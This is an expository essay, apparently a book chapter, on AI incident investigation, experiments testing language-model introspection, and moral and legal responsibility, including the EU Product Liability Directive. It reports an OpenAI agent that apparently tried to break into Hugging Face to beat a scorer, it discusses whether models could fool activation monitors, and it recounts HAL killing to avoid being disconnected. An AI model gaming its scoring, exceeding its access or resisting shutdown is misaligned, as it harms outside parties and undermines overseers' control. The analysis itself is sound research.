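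OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and mostly limited it to one week. It could also redact the report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Some LessWrong readers refused to call the result independent, partly because METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to investigate future incidents. Before publishing its findings, METR had argued that outside researchers should ideally carry out such inquiries, or at least review them, and that the inquiries should also cover how training and deployment produced the motives.

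The investigators could not run the most useful check because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. With access to it, they could have told fresh copies exactly how the scorer worked and seen whether they still tried to break into Hugging Face. If the copies had not tried, METR's account of the motive would have been much better supported.

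## Experiments on whether language models can report their own states

Language models now answer questions about themselves in fluent sentences, as Dennett hoped Cog would, and their builders can record everything that happens inside them. Researchers can therefore compare a model's account of what it did with what it actually did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", reports one such comparison.

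The researchers gave the model the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95. One group of features estimated that the answer was somewhere near 92. Another group used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools (add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens) rather than the mechanism they had traced.

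The model's explanation is a correct way to add 36 and 59, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake. The mistake probably arose because models learn to add and to explain addition from different examples. Training adjusts the weights to produce right answers by whatever method reduces the error. It also adjusts them to produce the explanations that people write down, but nothing in training makes the model's explanation match its method.

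A model that is wrong about how it did a sum might still be right about other things about itself, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could presumably have reported a headache. To test this, researchers first have to decide what counts as a genuine report.

### Three standards

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) set the most lenient standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and is caused by that state or mechanism. Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described reading it aloud several times while revising. This report met neither condition, because the model cannot read aloud and the description most likely came from the many human accounts of writing in its training text.

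Their example of a report that passes is about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If the network gives fragment i a score z(i), the program chooses that fragment with a probability proportional to e^(z(i)/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible fragments, with scores of 2 and 0, the program picks the first 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88 per cent at 1, and 73 per cent at 2. The program applies T after the network has produced its scores, so the network never receives T as an input.

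Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer, so Comșa and Shanahan accepted these reports as a minimal case of introspection. They offered the reports as illustrations and did not measure how often Gemini was right.

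Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she reads it and says that she has a fever, her report is accurate and her fever caused it, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its way of finding out about its own state, though it needn't be infallible, is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

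In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set the third and strictest standard. They require that the model have an advantage over outsiders and that its report come from a part of the model that represents the state as a state of the model. They compare this to the difference between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective one, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size might be right nearly every time, but it would not be reflective in this sense.

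The same report of a high temperature can pass or fail, depending on how the model arrived at it:

| How the model arrives at "HIGH" | Causal link | Advantage over an outsider | Represents the state as its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads the odd sentence it has just written | Yes, if the temperature made the sentence odd | No, since anyone can read the sentence | No |
| A direct connection from the setting makes the word "HIGH" more likely | Yes | Yes, if outsiders can't see the setting | No |
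| It has a signal for how random its own choices are, and also uses it to decide when to double-check an answer | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Probably |

Song and colleagues tested the first of these. They had four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and collected three sentences for each combination of style, subject and temperature, for a total of 567 per model. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature.

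They then took the sentences written at 0.5 or below and at 1.5 or above, and had all four models judge them. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's, and they did no better than chance in either case. This is a problem even for the lenient standard. A single report can be accurate and caused by the temperature, as Gemini's seem to have been, but people have little reason to rely on the next report when reports as a group are no better than guesses.

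For someone who wants evidence about a machine, the second standard matters most, because it determines whether the machine's reports add anything. The smoke alarm is useful even though it fails the third standard. But the third standard becomes important when people rely on reports in new conditions, because a mechanism that responds to a cue, such as unusually large activations, will go wrong wherever the cue occurs without the state or the state occurs without the cue.

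### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained a model to answer questions about what it would do in imaginary situations, such as whether its reply to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on records of the first model's actual behaviour and asked it the same questions. The first model's predictions were more accurate, but according to Comșa and Shanahan, the advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

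A model could do this by internally working out the reply it would give and then checking which option that reply favours, a possibility Binder and colleagues acknowledged. Such a model would meet the second standard but not the third, because it would be using its ordinary ability to answer the prompt without representing anything about its own processing. The result also has limited practical value, because anyone with black-box access can give the model the prompt and see what it does.

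Song and two colleagues had earlier looked for the same kind of advantage in models that nobody had trained to predict themselves. Their paper *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) studied 21 open models, whose weights anyone can download. A model's knowledge of grammar shows in the probabilities it assigns to sentences. If it gives "the keys are on the table" a higher probability than "the keys is on the table", it has in some sense learned the rule. The researchers compared these probabilities with the answers the models gave when asked directly which sentences were grammatical.

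Most models have learned the same grammar, so a model's answers would match its own probabilities fairly well even if it had no access to its own internal states. The researchers therefore tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. They found no evidence of a better match. Similar models predicted each other about as well as they predicted themselves.

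### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Singh and colleagues call *Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each shopping for something different, such as a condo or a refrigerator. Each person cared about five attributes, each weighted by a random number between −100 and 100.

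Suppose a shopper choosing a washing machine gives noise a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 40. Machine A is 20 per cent of the way up the range for noise and halfway up the range for capacity, so it scores −20 + 20 = 0. Machine B is 60 per cent of the way up for noise and at the top for capacity, so it scores −60 + 40 = −20, and the shopper prefers A. The models were trained on 5,000 choices like this but were never given the weights.

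The researchers used the models' new choices to estimate the weights they were using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87 for the two models, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. After further training on examples of accurate reports, these correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for shoppers who had not appeared in the examples.

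The weights were random, so the models could not guess them from common preferences. People generally dislike noise, for example, but this shopper likes it and is indifferent to price. Copies of the models without the special training could not report the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. The separate conversations also prevented the models from reading their own earlier choices.

Training the models to report accurately also improved their reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For kinds of choices that appeared in none of the training, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other.

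The models did succeed in reporting the weights, but with large errors. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.74 for about 55 per cent. Plunkett and colleagues also pointed out that the models may have learned each shopper's tastes as a separate fact during training and looked it up when asked. Similarly, a person can know that she is impatient because others have told her, without noticing any impatience as she decides.

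### Concepts injected into the activations

The best-known experiment changes a model's internal state on purpose and then asks the model about it. Its author, the first author of Anthropic's study of addition, had the advantage of knowing exactly what he had put there. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proceeded as follows:

1. He recorded a model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations on the same prompt with other words. The difference served as the pattern for "bread".
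2. He told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it noticed one on this trial.
3. On some trials he added the pattern to the activations in one layer while the model read the question and answered it. On control trials he added nothing.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, state that there was an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept.

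The last condition matters because a model that has already written "bread" can infer from its own text that something is odd, as an outsider could.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with 50 different words. This rate was for the most favourable injection strength and the most favourable layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the ordinary released models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Models usually failed to detect a pattern that was too weak, and their answers became confused or garbled if it was too strong. Sometimes an answer denied any injection while clearly showing the effects of one. After an injection of "ocean", one answer reported no injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

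Lindsey checked several less interesting explanations. The patterns did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, which counts against a general bias towards yes. The model might also have reported an injection because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore tried a version in which it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of injections. Random patterns were detected in only 9 of 100 trials, and they had to be stronger.

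The model did much better when the prompt explained the experiment. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers gave any sign that the model had recognised the injected concept. He also warns against believing other details in successful answers, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", because the experiment could verify only whether the model had detected an injection and identified the concept.

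In another experiment, Lindsey tested reports of intention by writing an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asking whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model often claimed that it had meant to write it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. This also implies that someone who can alter a model's activations can make it claim, in some sense sincerely, that it meant to write a word somebody else wrote.

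Two conversations in the main experiment can contain the same text up to the answer and differ only in the injection, so an outsider who reads only that text cannot tell them apart. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment gives the model privileged access. Lindsey sets a condition much like their third standard, but concedes that he has only indirect evidence that it is met.

### What a simple classifier can do

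Singh and colleagues criticise two kinds of experiment. Li Ji-An and colleagues introduced the first kind in 2025. They recorded a model's activations as it read short descriptions of good and bad behaviour, chose a pattern in those activations, and labelled each sentence by how strongly it showed the pattern. They then gave the model some of the labelled sentences in a new prompt and asked it to label others. The model did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that it could monitor its own activations.

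However, a sentence's activations depend on what it says. If the sentences labelled 1 are mostly about bad behaviour, the model can learn to predict the labels from the text alone, without observing its activations. Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they shuffled the moral labels before using them to choose the pattern, so that the pattern had no connection to good or bad behaviour. A model that could observe its activations should have been able to report this pattern too, but its accuracy fell almost to the level it would get by always giving the more common label. Second, for patterns chosen without moral labels, they trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent each word before the network has processed it. This classifier had no access to the model's internal state, yet it did at least as well as the model.

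They found the same problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, such as by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict whether "Paris" would be weakly, moderately or strongly present in its own layers. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma.

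The comparison shows that the answers can be found without inside access, so these results are not evidence of privileged access. It doesn't show how the models found their answers, because the classifier learned from 450 examples and the models from only 30.

### A manipulated prompt

The second criticism is that Lindsey's experiment cannot distinguish a model that detects that someone has altered its activations from one that detects only that something is unusual. In his trials, either both are true or neither is, so the two models would score equally well. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they left the activations alone but began the prompt with insistent instructions, for instance that the model is obsessed with sushi and must relate everything to it.

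They tried this on five open models. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection of any kind, but the other four often reported one when only the prompt had changed. The appendix to their paper gives these rates for two of the four, when the only possible answers were an injection or nothing:

| What the researchers did | Gemma-3-27B reported an injection | Llama-3.1-8B reported an injection |
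|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| Injected a concept | 10.9% | 35.8% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 48.5% | 32.9% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt was strange but nothing had been injected as when there was an injection. However, telling a model to think constantly about sushi is also a way of introducing a thought, and the models had no better answer available. Singh and colleagues therefore ran the test again with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one wording, when there was an injection, Llama-3.1-70B reported an injection 40 per cent of the time and a manipulated prompt 38 per cent of the time. When the prompt had been manipulated, it reported a manipulated prompt 28 per cent of the time and an injection 17 per cent of the time, and mostly reported that nothing had happened.

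These results are good evidence that the open models were not detecting alterations to their activations as such. However, the instructions about sushi were in the prompt, so a model that read it carefully could have identified those trials without any access to its internal states. The models' failure to do so suggests that they had trouble with the task itself, which may partly explain the results. A better model might pass this test by reading alone, and Singh and colleagues agree that passing would not meet their third standard.

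The criticism applies less directly to Claude. Singh and colleagues could not test the model that Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations. In each open model they tested, the best layer they found for detecting injections was between layers 2 and 8, very near the input, whereas in Lindsey's model it was about two-thirds of the way through. An injection into the second of Llama's 80 layers may affect the network much as a change of wording would, which would make it less surprising that Llama confused the two. An injection deep in the network might be easier to distinguish from text. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could often name a concept he had injected while they read an unrelated sentence, and could still copy out the sentence correctly.

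Lindsey also required the model to name the right concept, which it could not do from a general sense that something is wrong. But two simple mechanisms might be enough together. One could detect that something is unusual and make the model answer "yes", and the injected pattern could then make "bread" the most likely next word. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate abilities, since models often detect an injection but guess a common word when they have to name it.

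Lindsey's experiment therefore shows that some injections cause Claude to give accurate reports that nobody could derive from the text, but not that Claude represents these states as its own. The criticism does little to weaken Plunkett and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access, since they used random weights to prevent guessing from the input.

### Shared machinery for deciding and reporting

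If a model reports its tastes merely by retrieving a stored fact about them, the report and the decision should depend on different parts of the network. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for the parts that produce each in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). They repeated the shopping experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models, training a small set of added weights called an adapter and keeping the original weights unchanged. They never trained the models to report anything.

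The largest model learned to choose as intended before it learned to report accurately. After 1,000 steps of training, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. By then, the information about the shoppers' preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of the network that put things into words can use this information only if it appears in an early enough layer. Consistent with this, a smaller model with 40 layers reported much more accurately when they confined its training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

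They then built 32 pairs of models, training both models in each pair on the same new shopper. One model started from the early version and reported inaccurately, and the other started from the late version and reported accurately. For every component of the adapter, they calculated how much it contributed to the model's choices and how much to its reports, then measured the similarity between the two sets of contributions. A similarity of 1 would mean that the components contributed to choices and reports in the same proportions, and about 0 would mean that the two sets were unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

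Atkinson and colleagues also switched off most of an adapter, keeping only the components that mattered most for one task, and tested the adapter on the other task. They could reproduce a given share of the adapter's effect with 8 to 12 times fewer components in the accurate reporters. This supports the idea that an accurate report and the decision it describes have a common cause inside the model.

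The test doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it might eventually help with reports that people can't verify. But the scores overlap so much that the test can distinguish only groups of models, not individual ones. All the models that reported accurately also started from the later version, so some of the difference could come from longer training rather than accuracy. A preference with five fixed weights is also much simpler than most of what people would like a model to explain.

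The experiment also raises a difficulty for the second standard. To estimate a shopper's weights, Atkinson and colleagues either averaged 24 reports from the model, each listing five numbers, or analysed 16 of its choices, each a single letter. An outsider could therefore get the weights from fewer and shorter responses by using the choices. An outsider limited to reading one conversation would learn more by asking the model, but one who can give it new choices might as well observe what it chooses.

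In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) tries training models to report states that researchers can read off exactly. Proprioception is people's sense of where their limbs are. Many large models divide each layer into sections called experts and send each fragment of text to only a few of them. One of Geiping's questions asks which expert in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Researchers can check the answer against the computer's records, and in a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right about 0.4 per cent of the time.

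Geiping reports that models can learn to answer a range of such questions without losing their other abilities. He argues that the training has to use records from the current model, because each round of training changes the weights. An old record describes a state that the model may no longer be in, so the model could only learn to guess it from the text. His definition does not cover how the model produces a report internally, so a model could satisfy it without meeting the third standard.

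### Self-reports as evidence

The value of a self-report depends on how often the model is right and how common the reported condition is. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials, but a model with a false-alarm rate of almost 3 per cent would have a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. Suppose the rate is 3 per cent and the model correctly reports 20 per cent of injections. If half of all conversations contain an injection, a report of one is right about 87 per cent of the time. If only one conversation in a thousand contains an injection, a report is right less than 1 per cent of the time. In an experiment like Lindsey's, the absence of a report is weak evidence that there was no injection. If half the conversations contain an injection, then even with no false alarms, 44 per cent of the conversations without a correct report contain an injection.

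Training can improve these rates. Singh and colleagues mention a study by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa in which a model trained to notice injections detected 95.5 per cent of them without a false alarm. For each kind of state, there is also a way to check the report from outside:

| State reported | Accuracy so far | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | No better than chance in four models | Look up the setting |
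| Method of calculation | Wrong for the sum 36 + 59, with no general rate | Trace the mechanism, then alter a step and see whether the answer changes as predicted |
| Weights behind trained choices | Correlation of about 0.5, or 0.75 after training in reporting | Estimate the weights from new choices |
| Injected concept, without training for the task | About 20% detected by one of the best models, no false alarms in 100 trials | Rerun the prompt on a clean copy and compare activations |
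| Injected concept, after training for the task | 95.5% detected in one model, no false alarms | The same comparison |

Some of these checks rely on activations, which would be a problem if models could disguise them. Lindsey found that Claude models represented a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when he told them to think about it while writing something else than when he told them not to. This shows some control, but the prompt had named the word. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models a harder task. The models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score calculated from their activations, without being told what the score measured. Any effects were small and varied with the model and the set of sentences. These models, at least, would probably have had difficulty fooling a monitor if they didn't know how it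 worked.

None of these experiments gives an error rate for the reports investigators most want, such as an agent's account of why it broke into another company's computers. Such an account can still suggest experiments, such as the one on fresh copies, which METR's investigators could not run.

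## Who is responsible when no one can explain the failure

When an investigation ends without finding a cause, people still have to decide who should answer for the harm. They may want someone to blame, someone to explain what went wrong, or someone to pay. These may be different people. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate.

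### Control and knowledge

Philosophers disagree about exactly what makes someone blameworthy, but they usually require that she had enough control over what happened and that she knew, or was in a position to know, the facts that made her action wrong. A factory worker who pinches a hose because a colleague falls against him lacks control. Someone who forces open a washing machine door may not know that the drum is full, but her ignorance is a poor excuse if she could easily have looked through the glass.

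Opacity threatens the knowledge condition in two ways. It can prevent people from foreseeing a harm, and after the failure it can hide the evidence of what they could have foreseen. The makers of the Therac-25 could not reproduce its malfunction, but that did not excuse them for telling a hospital that an overdose was impossible. Nobody found out what set off the false readings on Qantas flight 72, so nobody can say whether someone should have prevented them.

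### The responsibility gap

It is usually clear who answers for an ordinary machine. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a candle. If the owner burns down his house while using it normally, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because the owner never took on the job of controlling an explosive. Matthias argued that this rule breaks down for machines that learn:

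1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over the machine.
2. The makers and operators of some learning machines cannot adequately predict or control what they do. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned from its weights, the machine may keep changing as it works, and it may work too fast or too far away for anyone to supervise it.
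3. Nobody else has enough control either.
4. So for some of what these machines do, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.
5. People will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody can justly answer, unless moral practice and the law change.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but it could not have predicted this wait. A machine that learns this way has to make some errors, so Matthias did not regard them as merely a flaw in the product.

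The second premise is weaker for today's language models than for his lift, because the models normally don't keep learning while in use and a company can test the same model it sells. Even so, the company may be able to estimate how often the model gives a dangerous answer but not predict which customer will get one.

### What is left of the gap

That estimate may be enough for blame. Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking doesn't know whom she will hit, and her ignorance makes her conduct worse. People who deploy a machine they cannot predict may be in a similar position. On this view, the first premise is false if it means that a person must be able to foresee the machine's particular action.

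Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that might make errors without a proper warning, but considered this a separate matter. He also thought statistics were no help, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. But a person can be reckless without being certain of harm. If a company knows that its medical pump will give one patient in a hundred an overdose, and sells it anyway, it is to blame for the overdoses even though it could not have known which patients would get them. The company is much less to blame if the risk was tiny, it disclosed the risk, and the pump did far more good than harm.

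Other critics trace responsibility to people's earlier choices about what training data to use, when to stop testing, and what the machine would record. Ratti summarises an account of "meaningful human control" that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018, in a debate about autonomous weapons. They require the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, and its decisions to be traceable to the technical and moral understanding of at least some of the people involved. Anyone who thinks developers can meet these conditions rejects the second and third premises, which claim that nobody has enough control. Kroll objects to calling software inscrutable on similar grounds.

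However, tracing a failure to a choice does not show that the choice was bad. Investigators traced the Qantas dive to an algorithm that Airbus's engineers had reviewed, assessed and simulated. The engineers controlled what they wrote, but it is much harder to show that they should have known about the algorithm's weakness.

Lawmakers can also require someone to pay without blaming anyone. On this reply, the sixth step is wrong because someone can justly answer for the harm even though nobody may deserve blame for it. Matthias mostly discussed moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the step look more plausible than it is, but he did mention taxes and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

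If all three replies succeed, the only harms left in the gap are those from machines that people built and used with reasonable care. Nobody deserves blame for these, but the same is true of many accidents that involve no learning machine. Matthias himself says that nobody is responsible when a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. The harder problem is evidence, because if nobody can explain a failure, nobody can be sure whether it was this kind of accident or somebody was careless.

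### How blame goes missing, or lands on the wrong person

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were making it harder to hold people to account. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who returned to her essay with machine learning in mind, list the four barriers she identified:

- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to attribute the harm to any of them.
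- **Bugs.** Developers treat software errors as unavoidable, like bad weather.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the computer as if it had made a moral choice.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim the rights of owners over their software but refuse to answer for the damage it does.

These barriers can hide people who had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. Large programs nearly always contain mistakes, for instance, but any particular mistake may still have been avoidable. The Therac-25's programmers could have prevented the overdose in Yakima by storing a fixed number instead of a counter that returned to zero. Developers of learned models can make a similar excuse by pointing out that every model has an error rate, but that doesn't explain why they considered the rate acceptable.

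People may also blame whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". An operator who barely controlled an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation.

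An operator in this position may still have done something wrong. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver deserved some blame, but her guilt doesn't settle whether Uber deserved some too. The sub-postmasters whom British courts convicted on Horizon's figures had less control over the system than she did, and many had done nothing wrong.

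### Could the machine be to blame?

When no person seems to deserve the blame, people may be tempted to blame the machine. Dennett (1997) considered this possibility in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, using the example of HAL 9000, the computer that kills four astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. MIT Press republished the essay as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020).

English and American law generally requires a guilty mind for a crime such as murder. Dennett points out that this need not involve remorse or any other emotion, and that many programs already have purposes and beliefs of a limited kind. He thought that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue deserved the credit for beating Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, because Deep Blue found the winning moves and its designers did not. For moral responsibility, though, he wanted more:

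1. The machine must have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it can notice and criticise how it thinks.
2. It must know enough about the world, and have at least a little understanding of what life is like for people.
3. It must have no adequate excuse, such as insanity, brainwashing that leaves it unable to respond to reasons, or duress.

HAL seems to meet the first two conditions, since it remarks on its own suspicions and its difficulty in putting them out of its mind. Dennett considers two possible defences without reaching a firm verdict. A cosmic ray could have disturbed one of HAL's chips, which he compares to insanity. Or HAL might have killed in self-defence, because the crew planned to disconnect it and it may not have understood that they could switch it back on.

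Robert Sparrow objected in *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper on autonomous weapons, that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can't punish a machine that can't suffer. Dennett's observation that unemotional killers are still guilty does not answer this, since they can still suffer in prison. It is also doubtful whether a machine has the thoughts about its own thoughts that Dennett requires. People have written many sentences about regretting what they wanted, so a language model can write one too, and the experiments on self-report give little reason to take it at face value.

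A more practical worry is that makers could use a guilty machine as a scapegoat. Dennett argues that Deep Blue's designers did not beat Kasparov, just as Kasparov's teachers did not beat Deep Blue in the games he won. But designers, unlike teachers, can rewrite their machine's memory and sell thousands of copies of it. Even if HAL were guilty of murder, its makers might also be guilty of building it badly or sending it into space without adequate tests.

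Being able to report a state is different from being answerable for it. A smoke alarm reports smoke, and a language model may accurately report a concept a researcher has injected, but neither owes anyone a justification. Someone who is answerable has to respond when others ask for her reasons, and to make amends or change her behaviour if the reasons were bad. She may have to do this even if she can't report the relevant state. A driver who doesn't know why he fell asleep at the wheel, for example, still has to answer to the people he injured. More accurate self-reports would therefore make machines better sources of evidence, but would not by themselves make them responsible.

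### Negligence and strict liability

Civil courts can often decide who pays without settling these questions. Suppose a patient's insulin pump gives her a large overdose at home one night that nobody ordered. She recovers, but her medical bills and lost wages come to €40,000. The pump restarted and erased its records, and it passes every test afterwards.

If the patient sues for negligence, she has to show that the maker owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test of carelessness, comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the maker sold 100,000 pumps and could have added a second check on every dose for €3 a pump, or €300,000 in total. If the check would have prevented ten overdoses like hers, at €40,000 each, it would have saved €400,000,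 and the maker was careless to leave it out. If it would have prevented only five, saving €200,000, the maker acted reasonably and the patient bears her own loss.

Even if the maker was careless, the patient still has to show that the check would have prevented her own overdose, which is hard when nobody knows the cause. Some courts will infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it, but a maker could reply that electronic parts sometimes fail even when people are careful.

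Strict liability applies whether or not the maker was careless. The patient has to prove only that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. The maker then has to pay even if the extra check would have been a waste of money. But the patient may find it hard to prove a defect in a pump that passes all its tests.

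In 2015, the European Union's Court of Justice made it easier for some patients to prove that a device was defective. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the court ruled that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. The owner of the insulin pump could use a similar argument if other pumps of the same model had often given overdoses. If hers was the first to do so, she would need another way to prove her case.

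### The European Union's new rules

She may find one in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. It keeps strict liability and counts software as a product. The patient still has the burden of proof, but several provisions make it lighter:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
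- The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, if the pump broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable or ordinary use caused the damage.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If she still faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or its connection to the damage, particularly because of technical complexity, the court presumes what she cannot prove. She must also show that it is likely.

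The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. An overdose that nobody ordered is probably an obvious malfunction, so this patient may not need the provision on excessive difficulties. That provision would matter more if a neural network had chosen a dose that was too high but not absurdly so. Even then, she would need some evidence besides the system's complexity that a defect was likely, such as similar overdoses in other patients.

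The maker also has a defence if it can prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it sold the pump or while the pump was still under its control. It isn't enough that the maker itself did not know. A defect can be discoverable even when its cause is not. For example, a company might learn from complaints that its pumps sometimes give overdoses without ever finding out why.

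Other provisions address the problems that Nissenbaum and Matthias described. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover the full amount from any one of them, so she doesn't have to work out each one's share. Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to her. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning, and a maker that still controls the software can't escape liability by showing that it became defective after the sale. Matthias's executive would still get nothing for his missed meeting, because the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for property and data used for work.

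The directive applies to products that companies first place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Products already on the market by then remain under the old rules.

Each member state also has to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. By August, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so and twelve other countries had drafts, but Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft in early December.

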